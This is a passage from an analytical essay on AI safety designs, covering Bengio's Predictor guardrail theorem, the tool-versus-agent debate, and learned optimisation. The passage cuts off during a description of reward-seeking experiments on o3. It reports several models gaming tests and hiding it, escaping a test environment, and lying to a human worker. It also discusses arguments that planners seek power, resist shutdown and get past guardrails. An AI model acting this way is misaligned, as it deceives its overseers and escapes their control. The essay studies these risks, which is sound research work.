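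Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$, over the whole course of its use, by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that always abstains. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Two quantities matter:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with randomly chosen starting weights.
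- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

Let $\nu_t$ be the probability that training has produced a given kind of Predictor by step $t$. The theorem is that at every step,

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof is short. The chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands $B$, of the chance of being in the band times the fraction of that band that is dangerous:

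$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le \sum_B \nu_t(B)\, C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$$

The last step works because the probabilities of being in each band add up to 1. If one in a trillion Predictors in the worst band were dangerous and training made dangerous ones a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If training made them a trillion times more common, the upper bound would be 1, so it would not limit the chance.

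The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The theorem formally requires that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exist and that training never produce a kind of Predictor that had zero probability at the start. For the result to be reassuring, $C_{\text{bad}}$ also has to be modest and $R_{\text{shell}}$ tiny. The researchers expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because training is consequence-invariant, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because coordinated errors are rare. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data.

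Bengio illustrated the rarity in his 2025 talk with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, a player choosing at random will play well throughout with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. But a network trained on expert games learns to play well fairly easily, because every example pushes it towards good moves. Rarity alone is therefore weak evidence of what training will produce. The argument also requires that training not push towards the dangerous Predictors, which is why $C_{\text{bad}}$ matters as much as $R_{\text{shell}}$.

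Readers who doubt the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can fall back on the case of unlimited computing power, in which the Predictor would converge on the posterior and the system would be as safe as a guardrail that used the posterior itself. The theorem, however, is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that people would actually deploy.

### Twenty underestimates

A small example shows how much the rarity assumption carries. Suppose a disaster requires the guardrail to underestimate the risk of 20 separate pump designs, all of which it should have blocked. Suppose also that, among Predictors in a given loss band, 1% make any one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 20 is

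$$0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

Now suppose that all 20 errors come from one shared feature of the network, such as an internal estimate of how long insulin keeps acting, which is too short in 1% of Predictors. Each error still occurs in 1% of Predictors, but the errors occur together, so 1% of Predictors make all 20. If training made such Predictors ten times more common, the theorem's bound would be $10^{-39}$ in the first case and 10% in the second.

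Mixing the two cases doesn't help much. If even one Predictor in a million has a shared fault of this kind, the fraction is about $10^{-6}$, however small the independent figure is. The result depends almost entirely on how common shared faults are, and multiplying small probabilities can't establish that.

The 2026 paper applies the calculation for independent errors to a larger example, in which a chatbot gradually harms 100 users and its guardrail has to make 100 errors for each of them. If each error has a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. The researchers say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the true fraction, including the effect of any shared faults.

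They also give a more detailed bound for the dangerous fraction of a band:

$$\exp\big(K_t + K_0 + \ln N - d\,\Psi\big)$$

Here $d$ is roughly the number of questions on which Predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi$ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rarer as $d$ grows. $N$ is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. $K_0$ allows for a bias in the random starting weights, and $K_t$ for any accidental tendency of training to select dangerous Predictors. Since $d$ is extremely large, the researchers expect the last term to dominate. They acknowledge that this term can collapse if harmful errors lie along "flat directions", in which networks can vary greatly without changing the loss.

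The shared fault in the pump example could be a case of this. A network answers all its questions with one set of weights, and it handles new questions by reusing features it learned on old ones. This makes it useful, but it also makes its errors unlikely to be independent.

Bengio's group partly addresses this by requiring training to give real weight to safety questions. A fault that distorted all of them would then raise the loss and move the Predictor into a worse band, which should deal with broad faults. But if training covered a million safety questions equally and a fault affected only the 20 that mattered, the loss would hardly change. The rarity assumption is therefore most doubtful for faults that are shared but narrow.

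### Searching for designs with a Predictor

A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't design anything. To use one in a design service, the scaffold has to do the searching. For the insulin pump, it could ask a separate generator for thousands of controllers and then ask the Predictor two questions about each: how likely it is to meet the specification, and how likely it is to cause harm. The scaffold would discard the ones that the guardrail rejects and show the company's engineers the best of the rest:

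$$d^* = \arg\max_{d\,\in\,\text{accepted}} Q(\text{specification met} \mid \text{build } d)$$

The closest thing to this in the 2025 plan is a method for designing experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator to suggest experiments in proportion to how much each would reduce uncertainty between competing theories. To estimate that reduction, the system picks a theory from the posterior, simulates the result that theory predicts, and calculates how much the result would shift the weights on the theories. People then run the experiments.

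In the night-time readings example, a good experiment would have volunteers lie on their sensors while a nurse takes blood samples. If the sensor reads low and the blood samples don't, the first theory becomes more likely. The system can work out which experiment is worth doing without carrying any out.

This fits the definition of a design service well. It would also improve on the weakest part of Drexler's architecture, the components that need to understand people. His selection argument gives little reason to think those components are free of hidden goals. The Predictor could have the same understanding of people without any training that rewards using it to influence the client.

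### How much danger moves to the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around the Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. They require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, auditable criteria. This helps because engineers can read a rule such as "choose the controller most likely to meet the specification" and object to it, which they can't do with an aim hidden in a network's weights.

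But reading the rule doesn't tell them what the search will find. Suppose the generator produces a million controllers, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and the guardrail misses one dangerous controller in a thousand. Ten dangerous controllers get through, along with 990,000 safe ones. A random pick would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, but the scaffold picks the controller with the highest score. If the ten dangerous ones score well because they dose more aggressively, the winner will probably be one of them.

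The Predictor in this example can be honest. The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that harmful errors would have to line up by chance, but a search selects for errors that line up. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this, because it only restricts how the Predictor learns, and the search happens afterwards. The 2025 plan contains a related warning that asking for plans of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. Picking highly probable plans can resemble maximising a reward, and when a goal is hard to reach safely, the search is more likely to find plans that exploit loopholes in the safety rules.

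In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a clever system could get past a weaker guardrail in the same way, by finding proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. Part of his answer is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions where it can't be trusted. This would help with unfamiliar designs, but the reliability estimate can itself be wrong, and a long enough search will find cases where both the answer and the estimate are wrong. The 2025 plan adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. For the pump, a shorter search would provide further protection, as would tests on simulated patients, because the simulator is unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes as the Predictor.

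Much of the danger therefore moves to the scaffold and the generator. The company would have less reason to fear that its evaluator is working against it, but more reason to worry that an honest evaluator has missed flaws in a design.

### Exclusions and missing experiments

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety argument, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only hidden goals that develop in the Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or one-off honest mistakes, such as underestimating a risk because the data set contains few patients with kidney disease.

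The paper lists further exclusions, such as several Predictors interacting and questions written to trick the system. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't count hazards for which the data contains no evidence. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000. The researchers suggest a total risk budget shared across answers, but leave the details to later work.

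To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the public should be able to ask questions only in the factual form, and not ask what an agent would do. A client then couldn't get a design from the predictor in the obvious way, by asking what an expert engineer would build, so the proposals would have to come from the generator.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It states what rewriting the training text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Earlier work had shown that neural networks can approximate a posterior over theories in narrow domains where the theories are short. According to the 2025 plan, nobody had yet done this at the scale of leading AI models. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scale.

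The researchers propose a way to test their claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Others could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because a fraction such as $10^{-12}$ is too small to measure by sampling. Nobody can calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly, so for now the theorem is more useful for identifying which conditions must hold than for establishing that they hold.

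A company that wanted such a guardrail soon would have to use the short-term version in the 2025 plan, which is an existing language model trained further to explain what might go wrong. That model would still have learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

### Objections to the Predictor

When a listener at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the meaning of unobserved statements. The Predictor might come to use "this controller is safe" to mean something closer to "engineers would call this controller safe". He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary model. The 2026 paper adds that a wrong meaning would fit badly with the paraphrases, measurements and contradictions elsewhere in the data. This is plausible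 for common words, but the data may contain less to correct the meaning of a technical term that appears mostly in marketing.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a system to report what it has learned when its training rewards only answers that people can check. Bengio doesn't claim to solve it, but he argues that with enough data and computing power the Predictor's confident statements would be reliable, even though it might fail to report something it has learned. Because future harm is uncertain, he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies within a given range, which has a definite answer. A guardrail can then treat "unknown" as a reason to withhold the output. A design service built this way would probably fail by withholding designs, and it wouldn't be very useful if it rejected most novel ones.

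Another listener worried that attackers could plant false statements in the training data. Bengio replied that only well-established records would get the factual form, so a planted claim would count only as something someone wrote. That protects against false text, but not against someone who tampers with the measurements or the labelling software. The 2026 paper doesn't rule out such attacks.

A more abstract objection is that the posterior itself might contain agents. A theory that explains the data well could include a being with an agenda, which would then influence the predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory's prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so a hidden agenda that takes ten bits to describe reduces the weight by a factor of 1,024. Computation used for scheming also leaves less for accurate prediction. This reply works if the agenda is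 added to an already complete theory, but it works less well if a very short theory happens to generate an intelligent being that makes the predictions, because the agenda would then add no bits. In 2026 the group added that an honest posterior containing a malicious agent would also predict the harm that agent does, which should trigger the guardrail.

Critics also doubt that a passive system can be a good scientist. Correlations in a fixed data set often fit several causal explanations, and researchers usually run experiments to decide between them. But the data set can include the results of past experiments, and the Predictor can help choose the next ones. The objection is stronger as a claim about speed, because a system that waits for people to run each test and for developers to retrain it will learn more slowly than one that experiments by itself. This may not matter much for an insulin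 pump, since clinical trials are slow anyway.

Wiblin, who conducted the 2026 interview, reports two other criticisms, that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory and that it might arrive too late to matter because progress at the leading companies is so fast and expensive. Bengio answers that the design can reuse the raw data, network architectures and training methods of today's models, so it need not cost more.

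### From predictor to agent

Wiblin also describes what had been the biggest practical objection, which is that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now says that it can become one without losing its guarantees. As he explained to 80,000 Hours, an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Choosing actions by that estimate produces an agent:

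$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(\text{goal achieved and safety goal met} \mid a)$$

This is close to the standard formula for an agent, with the Predictor supplying the probabilities and the user the goal. Bengio treats this easy conversion, which critics had considered a flaw in the plan, as the next step. He says the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety can be reused for a policy, a system trained to choose actions, as long as the training prevents the policy from exploiting the Predictor's errors.

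The 2026 theorem doesn't establish this. The paper puts agents built on the Predictor outside its scope, and warns that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude. LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. The claim may turn out to be right, since the user's goal would at least be explicit. But it needs a proof that holds while something is searching for the Predictor's mistakes, and the existing argument barely addresses that case. A design service needs the extension less, because people already take the actions, and an engineer can reject a bad controller before anyone builds it.

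## The argument that a strong planner is dangerous whatever its output

Drexler and Bengio both rely on people to reject bad proposals before anyone carries them out. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, doubt that this gives much protection once the planner is strong enough. They think most of the danger lies in the search for a plan, so it matters much less whether the system acts on the plan or only displays it.

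### Karnofsky's program and Yudkowsky's reply

The debate started with Karnofsky's tool AI. In an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the tool out as a short program, which Yudkowsky quoted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). It works like this:

1. Turn the user's request into a function $U$ that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action $a$, predict the outcome $F(a, D)$ from a fixed data set $D$.
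3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When no actions are left, report the leading one.

The first three steps compute

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(F(a, D))$$

which is close to the standard formula for an agent. Only the last step makes the program a tool. It breaks $a^*$ into parts and shows the user what each would lead to, at different times and under different assumptions.

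Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky hadn't explained how four parts of this program would work, including the parts that infer what the user wants and predict an action's effects. Suppose someone asks how to get a grandmother out of a burning house, and one of the plans destroys her music collection. Every plan has far too many effects to list, so a program that reports only the important ones has to take into account that people value music.

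Another unexplained part is how to find good plans without trying all of them. Google Maps doesn't check every route, for example. Yudkowsky would start with a standard search method and, if it was too slow, speed it up by accepting slightly worse routes. If the faster version accepts routes up to 20% longer than the shortest, many may qualify, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the driver sees. Similarly, a thousand pump controllers might score within 1% of the best, and the client would get whichever one the search found.

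Harder problems need a more inventive search. The result of any sequence of turns on a Rubik's Cube is easy to work out exactly, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code. What looks like a harmless loop over actions must therefore be capable of advanced research.

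The last part is explaining the result. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. In Yudkowsky's more worrying case, a planner offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't even confirm for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape, so they would have to trust the planner's answer.

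Designers might respond by scoring the tool on how well the client understands its predictions. Yudkowsky illustrated the risk with an example adapted from a commenter. A sick client asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the client will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The client despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction came true. If the tool were scored only on how good the final result is, it could instead give false predictions that led the client towards that result.

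Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more careful design. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. Fixed procedures with no utility function would do the printing and answering. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. He thought this kind of experiment was better than trying to develop a theory of safety before any working system existed.

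The sick client's tool chose its message for the effect it would have. Karnofsky's design avoids that problem by printing results with a fixed procedure, but Yudkowsky doubted that such a procedure could make them understandable. AIXI can represent the world in any form that predicts its inputs, so nobody would know what its internal variables referred to. Turning them into clear sentences seemed to require some reasoning about what people would understand. Karnofsky pointed out that developers routinely build readable interfaces for programs whose raw calculations nobody could follow. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI would be more like the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, by blending 107 algorithms.

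Language models have since made the first part of the program much less mysterious, because they understand ordinary requests well. They don't meet Karnofsky's condition on explanations, though, since developers train them to give answers that people approve of. The pump company can get closer to his design because it has a written specification, a simulator to predict outcomes, and a finished control program that its engineers can test without trusting the explanation. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer has nothing as good to work with.

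In 2012 Yudkowsky still allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best approach. He claimed that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, and that the phrase "just make suggestions" did not yet amount to a design. Later arguments were more pessimistic.

### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), argued that a tool would often recommend its own conversion into an agent:

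1. A user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the user's resources.
2. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
3. The tool is one of those resources, and a uniquely effective one if it is very intelligent.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the more intelligent the tool is, the better this plan becomes.

The recommendation needn't be so explicit. A complicated plan could have this as a side effect, or could involve copying the tool's software into an agent. The tool could also arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice.

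A reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create agents. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. This is correct, but clients can limit the kind of answer as well as when the service stops. The pump specification requires a control program that fits on the pump's chip, which excludes a proposal that the service run every pump over the internet, however well that might work. Armstrong's argument applies when a client will accept any kind of plan that reaches a goal.

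Even then, the client can decline the plan, and a tool that only ranks plans has no reason to prefer that the client accept. Armstrong suggested that the tool might be motivated to conceal this part of its plan, depending on its preferences. But that motive doesn't follow from ranking plans alone. A tool that had it would already have preferences about which plans people adopt, so it would be an agent in the relevant sense.

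The rest of the argument is mostly about the people who use the service. Its recommendation to build an agent may be correct, and a client under competitive pressure would have a good reason to accept it. If engineers gradually stop reading the service's proposals before they build them, they may also never face a clear decision about whether to create an agent. Armstrong acknowledged that he could easily construct a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalised.

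### Plans that are dangerous whoever wrote them

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger doesn't depend on anything special about agents. By a plan he means a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard enough to reach. His example of an ambitious goal is inventing a fast-running software emulation of a human brain. The argument goes roughly as follows:

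1. Achieving such a goal usually requires gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates potential threats, almost regardless of the goal.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.
4. The vast majority of plans that would achieve the goal would therefore kill everyone if someone carried them out.
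5. Current machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans resemble random draws from the successful ones more than they resemble what brilliant humans would come up with.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies this to an oracle. Wentworth expects that most possible plans don't work, that most of the ones that work involve seeking power, and that most ways of seeking power are bad for people. A careful client would have to recognise and reject a great many bad plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth suspects that people instead imagine asking for 100 plans to cure cancer and finding about half of them reasonable.

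A simple calculation shows how much depends on the mix of plans. Let $p$ be the fraction of the service's plans that are safe, and let $m$ be the fraction of dangerous plans that reviewers approve by mistake. If the reviewers approve every safe plan, the probability that an approved plan is safe is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}$$

Suppose reviewers miss one dangerous plan in a thousand. If half of all plans are safe, about 99.9% of approved plans are safe. If only one plan in a million is safe, that figure falls to about 0.1%, even though the reviewers are just as good. People who disagree about whether review works may therefore be disagreeing about what share of plans are safe.

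The count of all possible plans would determine $p$ only if the service drew from them at random, and developers don't build systems that way. A service trained on human engineering will probably start from designs similar to ones people have made. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly objected that training favours simple networks rather than picking evenly among all those that perform well.

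Bensinger responds to the appeal to human examples by arguing that a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model isn't like a cloud. If a network that learned by imitation could invent things no person can, it would probably work very differently from a person, which is a good reason not to assume its plans will be humanlike. This doesn't show that they will resemble random plans, and $p$ may well depend on how far the task goes beyond the examples. It may also depend on how much the service searches, since keeping the best of a million candidates can take it further from human practice than keeping the best of ten.

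### Where bounded design tasks fall

Bensinger's argument doesn't seem to apply to the pump controller. Each candidate is a program that can only adjust a dose, and its score depends on simulated blood sugar. Gathering money or eliminating rivals wouldn't improve that score, so the scoring wouldn't lead a search to favour programs that would do these things. The selected program could still injure patients through an ordinary mistake. Asking for a plan to end deaths from diabetes is different, because any such plan needs money, institutions and the cooperation of millions of people, and more control over these would make success more likely.

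Richard Ngo made a related point in reply to the dialogue with Wentworth. He replaced "cure cancer" with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The same argument clearly fails for chess, though Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. A further reason is therefore needed to count curing cancer among the dangerous tasks. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice it.

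Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. The same commenter thought that a safe system could probably prove it, because the problem is tricky but isolated from the real world. A computer can also check every step of a formal proof, but not of a plan for curing cancer.

In an online debate with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky insisted that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", so calling a task intellectual doesn't make it safe. But he accepted that a system might prove a hard theorem using a huge stock of shallow patterns, without becoming an agent. He considered science more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular effects. He thought an AI that only analysed observations it had not influenced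 would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. Bengio's Predictor would be close to this middle case.

His deeper worry was that skills generalise. A system that learns to drive red cars will almost be able to drive blue ones. Similarly, the ability to plan experiments could be very close to the ability to plan against people.

Yudkowsky also doubted that safe systems would be useful enough. He expected the first developers of dangerously capable AI to have between three months and two years to do something that stopped everyone else from destroying the world with it. He said that if a rock could do this, he could build "a very safe rock". Soares made the same complaint about Drexler's services in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He argued that either the separate services lack the heart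 of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole safety problem.

This is mainly an objection to relying on modest services to protect the world. A company that wants a better pump doesn't need its design service to protect the world. The objection is a more serious problem for the larger hope that design services could provide most of the value of superhuman AI, because Bensinger's argument may apply to the most valuable tasks.

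### Long tasks and obstacles

Soares's own argument, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), concerns tasks that take a long time:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifted to a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach the original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target.
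3. If a system brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it "wants" that outcome in a behaviourist sense. This implies nothing about feelings or internal workings.
4. Skill at long tasks therefore comes with wanting things.
5. The system need not want what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans invented birth control.
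6. For a system that is good at overcoming obstacles, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a similar argument about research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which developers have to specify by its outcome. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence that more adaptable systems tend to perform better, reporting a correlation of 0.95 between a simple test of adaptability and results on a software-engineering benchmark.

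By Soares's definition, though, even a good insulin pump controller wants something, because it brings blood sugar back into range after a large meal, a missed meal or a run. It doesn't resist an engineer who removes the battery, because it has no model of engineers and no way to stop them. Wanting in this sense is dangerous only in a system that also understands a good deal about the world and can act on it.

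A general AI model understands a lot about the world, but critics reply that its target can come from the question. If a client asks how to achieve X, the model suggests ways around the obstacles to X, and if the client then asks about Y, it does the same for Y. Soares's definition may count both as wanting. But resisting shutdown requires a target that persists when the question changes. Systems could have such a target if Soares is right that they end up with the wrong targets, but he says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the rest.

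A later review of Soares's essay listed three ways to avoid the danger. A system's desire to act with integrity might be strong enough to override its other aims. Its wants might take a form that never makes betrayal attractive. Or people might choose not to build AI that completes long tasks by itself, and instead use oracles with people in the loop. A design service takes the third approach. If the pump's chip turns out to be too slow, the company changes the specification and asks again, so people, rather than the AI, bring the project back to its target.

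Defenders of Soares's view answer that this is hard to keep up on long tasks, because nobody can write the whole plan in advance. If a project involves 20 experiments in a row and each can have three results, a complete plan has $3^{20}$ branches, or about 3.5 billion. The service would have to recommend running an AI that decides as the results come in, or give people one step at a time, in which case they might follow steps whose purpose they didn't understand.

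This is a serious problem for a research programme but a smaller one for a finished design. The controller already contains its responses to future events, and engineers can test them. But designing the controller also involves overcoming obstacles, and a service that is good at this might look beyond its task for solutions. It might go from harmless steps, such as trying a different filter for the sensor readings, to taking computing time outside its budget. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* argues that developers can select research outputs for scientific value without rewarding any effect on the world, just as a chess program can reliably pick strong moves without avoiding being turned off. Developers can plausibly reward outputs this way, but only experiments on trained systems can establish how the resulting systems behave.

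### Are AIs just tools?

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were relying more on how actual models behaved. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and so can't make them docile tools just by wanting to. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the exact values that the tests expected, and users reported that it hid some of the cheating. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. When a worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic.

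The cheating example is the most relevant to a design service, because a model can cheat through its output alone. A controller generator could produce a program that recognises the simulated patients and gives doses that score well in simulation but work badly in real people. The o1 and GPT-4 examples depended on access to other software or to a human worker, which a scaffold could withhold. All three examples are good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for the claim Soares's argument depends on, that a model pursues one aim across unrelated tasks.

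### The factual questions behind the disagreement

One question is how much valuable work people can divide into bounded tasks with testable results. Ngo begins his written case by observing that AI systems with very little generality have solved several of the field's "grand challenges". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that such systems will not be able to do the most important tasks.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagree about how closely skill at science is linked to skill at gaining power. Ngo argues that evolution optimised human brains only a little for science and much more for things like taking over a tribe. He therefore expects that AI could surpass people at science while remaining comparatively bad at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agrees that science is probably the easier of the two to automate, but he thinks people who don't know what the skills have in common will overestimate the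 gap.

Nobody knows how the fraction of safe plans changes as tasks move beyond human examples. Developers could start to measure this on problems where experts can identify dangerous proposals. If the fraction fell steeply as the problems became harder, Wentworth's picture would look more plausible, and human review would be much less useful on the hardest tasks.

The remaining question is whether a planner's target changes with the request. A service that plans equally well for opposite goals on request shows little sign of the persistent wanting that Soares describes. If its proposals on unrelated tasks kept favouring the same outcome, such as its own continued use, the sceptics would have much stronger evidence. This is harder to test in a system that recognises the test and can hide its preference.

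## Whether skill at planning brings hidden goals with it

A planner needs a standard for telling good plans from bad ones. In the pump service, the client's specification and the simulator supply it. Training might also give the model another standard that nobody chose and that stays the same when the request changes. Researchers can explain fairly clearly how this could happen, and since 2025 they have had some measurements. So far, the measurements suggest that hidden goals depend less on how well a system plans than on what its developers reward.

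### How training can produce a search of its own

The usual account comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching. Training, like the designer, runs a search, in this case through possible settings of a network's weights. It often finds only a collection of useful habits, but it can also find a network that runs a search itself. No programmer wrote that network's objective, and training keeps it only because it has led to good scores so far.

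In their example, developers train a system to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the system then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. The pump service has a less visible version of this problem, because "keep patients in range" and "make the simulator report that patients are in range" earn the same score on every training run.

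Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain why training would favour a network that searches. Suppose training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, and that the tasks come in $N$ kinds that each need a different solution. Teaching the network to do $x$ bits of its own searching costs $f(x)$. The total optimisation that each task gets is then

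$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its effort among all the kinds of task, while the network can apply its whole search to its current task. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and learning an internal search that adds 20 bits to each task uses 400 of them. With one kind of task, fixed habits give 1,000 bits and learned search gives 620. With 100 kinds, habits give 10 bits per task and search gives 26. The two do equally well at 20 kinds.

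By this reasoning, habits could be enough for a network trained on one pump with one chip, but a service that designs thousands of different devices would probably learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow services for this reason, citing Drexler's report. They also suggest writing the search in ordinary code and using the network only for scoring, which is roughly what the pump service's scaffold does.

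Their account gives mixed support to Drexler's other ideas. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search, because it favours habits worked out in advance. That helps his argument from efficiency. But they expect a penalty on description length to encourage it, since a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn. Drexler's 2015 proposal to distil a learner to its shortest form might therefore select for a searcher. (He could answer that it would be a searcher with almost no facts about the world to plan with.)

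A network can learn to search without having a hidden goal about the world. It could search for controllers that keep patients in range and have no other goal, in any sense of "goal". Hubinger and colleagues assume search brings coherent objectives with it, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. They reported no experiments because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

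### Three ways to train a pump designer

Developers could train the network behind the pump service in at least three ways. They could have it predict the reports and code that human engineers write. They could reward it for each step that a reviewer approves, such as a draft requirement or a choice of sensor filter. Or they could let it produce complete controllers and reward it for how well these perform on simulated patients. The client would see the same interface in each case.

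Training a network to predict text does not reward it for anything that happens after it writes, so it does not directly push the network to develop aims about results. The network could still learn aims from the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting people may require something like human judgement inside the network, "complete with internal motives", and that the network could reuse this judgement for its own planning.

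Descriptions of AI systems in training data may also affect a model's behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work in which models were trained on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude cheats to get high scores, but didn't show it cheating. The models cheated more after training on some documents and less after training on others. A text predictor can therefore acquire a tendency by training on text about it, though such a tendency is not yet a lasting aim.

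### Versions of o3 that follow their grader

The best evidence about rewarding results comes from an experiment on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained heavily by reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training teaches a model reward-seeking, which means aiming for high scores from its grader, the automated process that judges its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

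Their solution was to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and some other party prefers the opposite. The other party might be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
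3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference.

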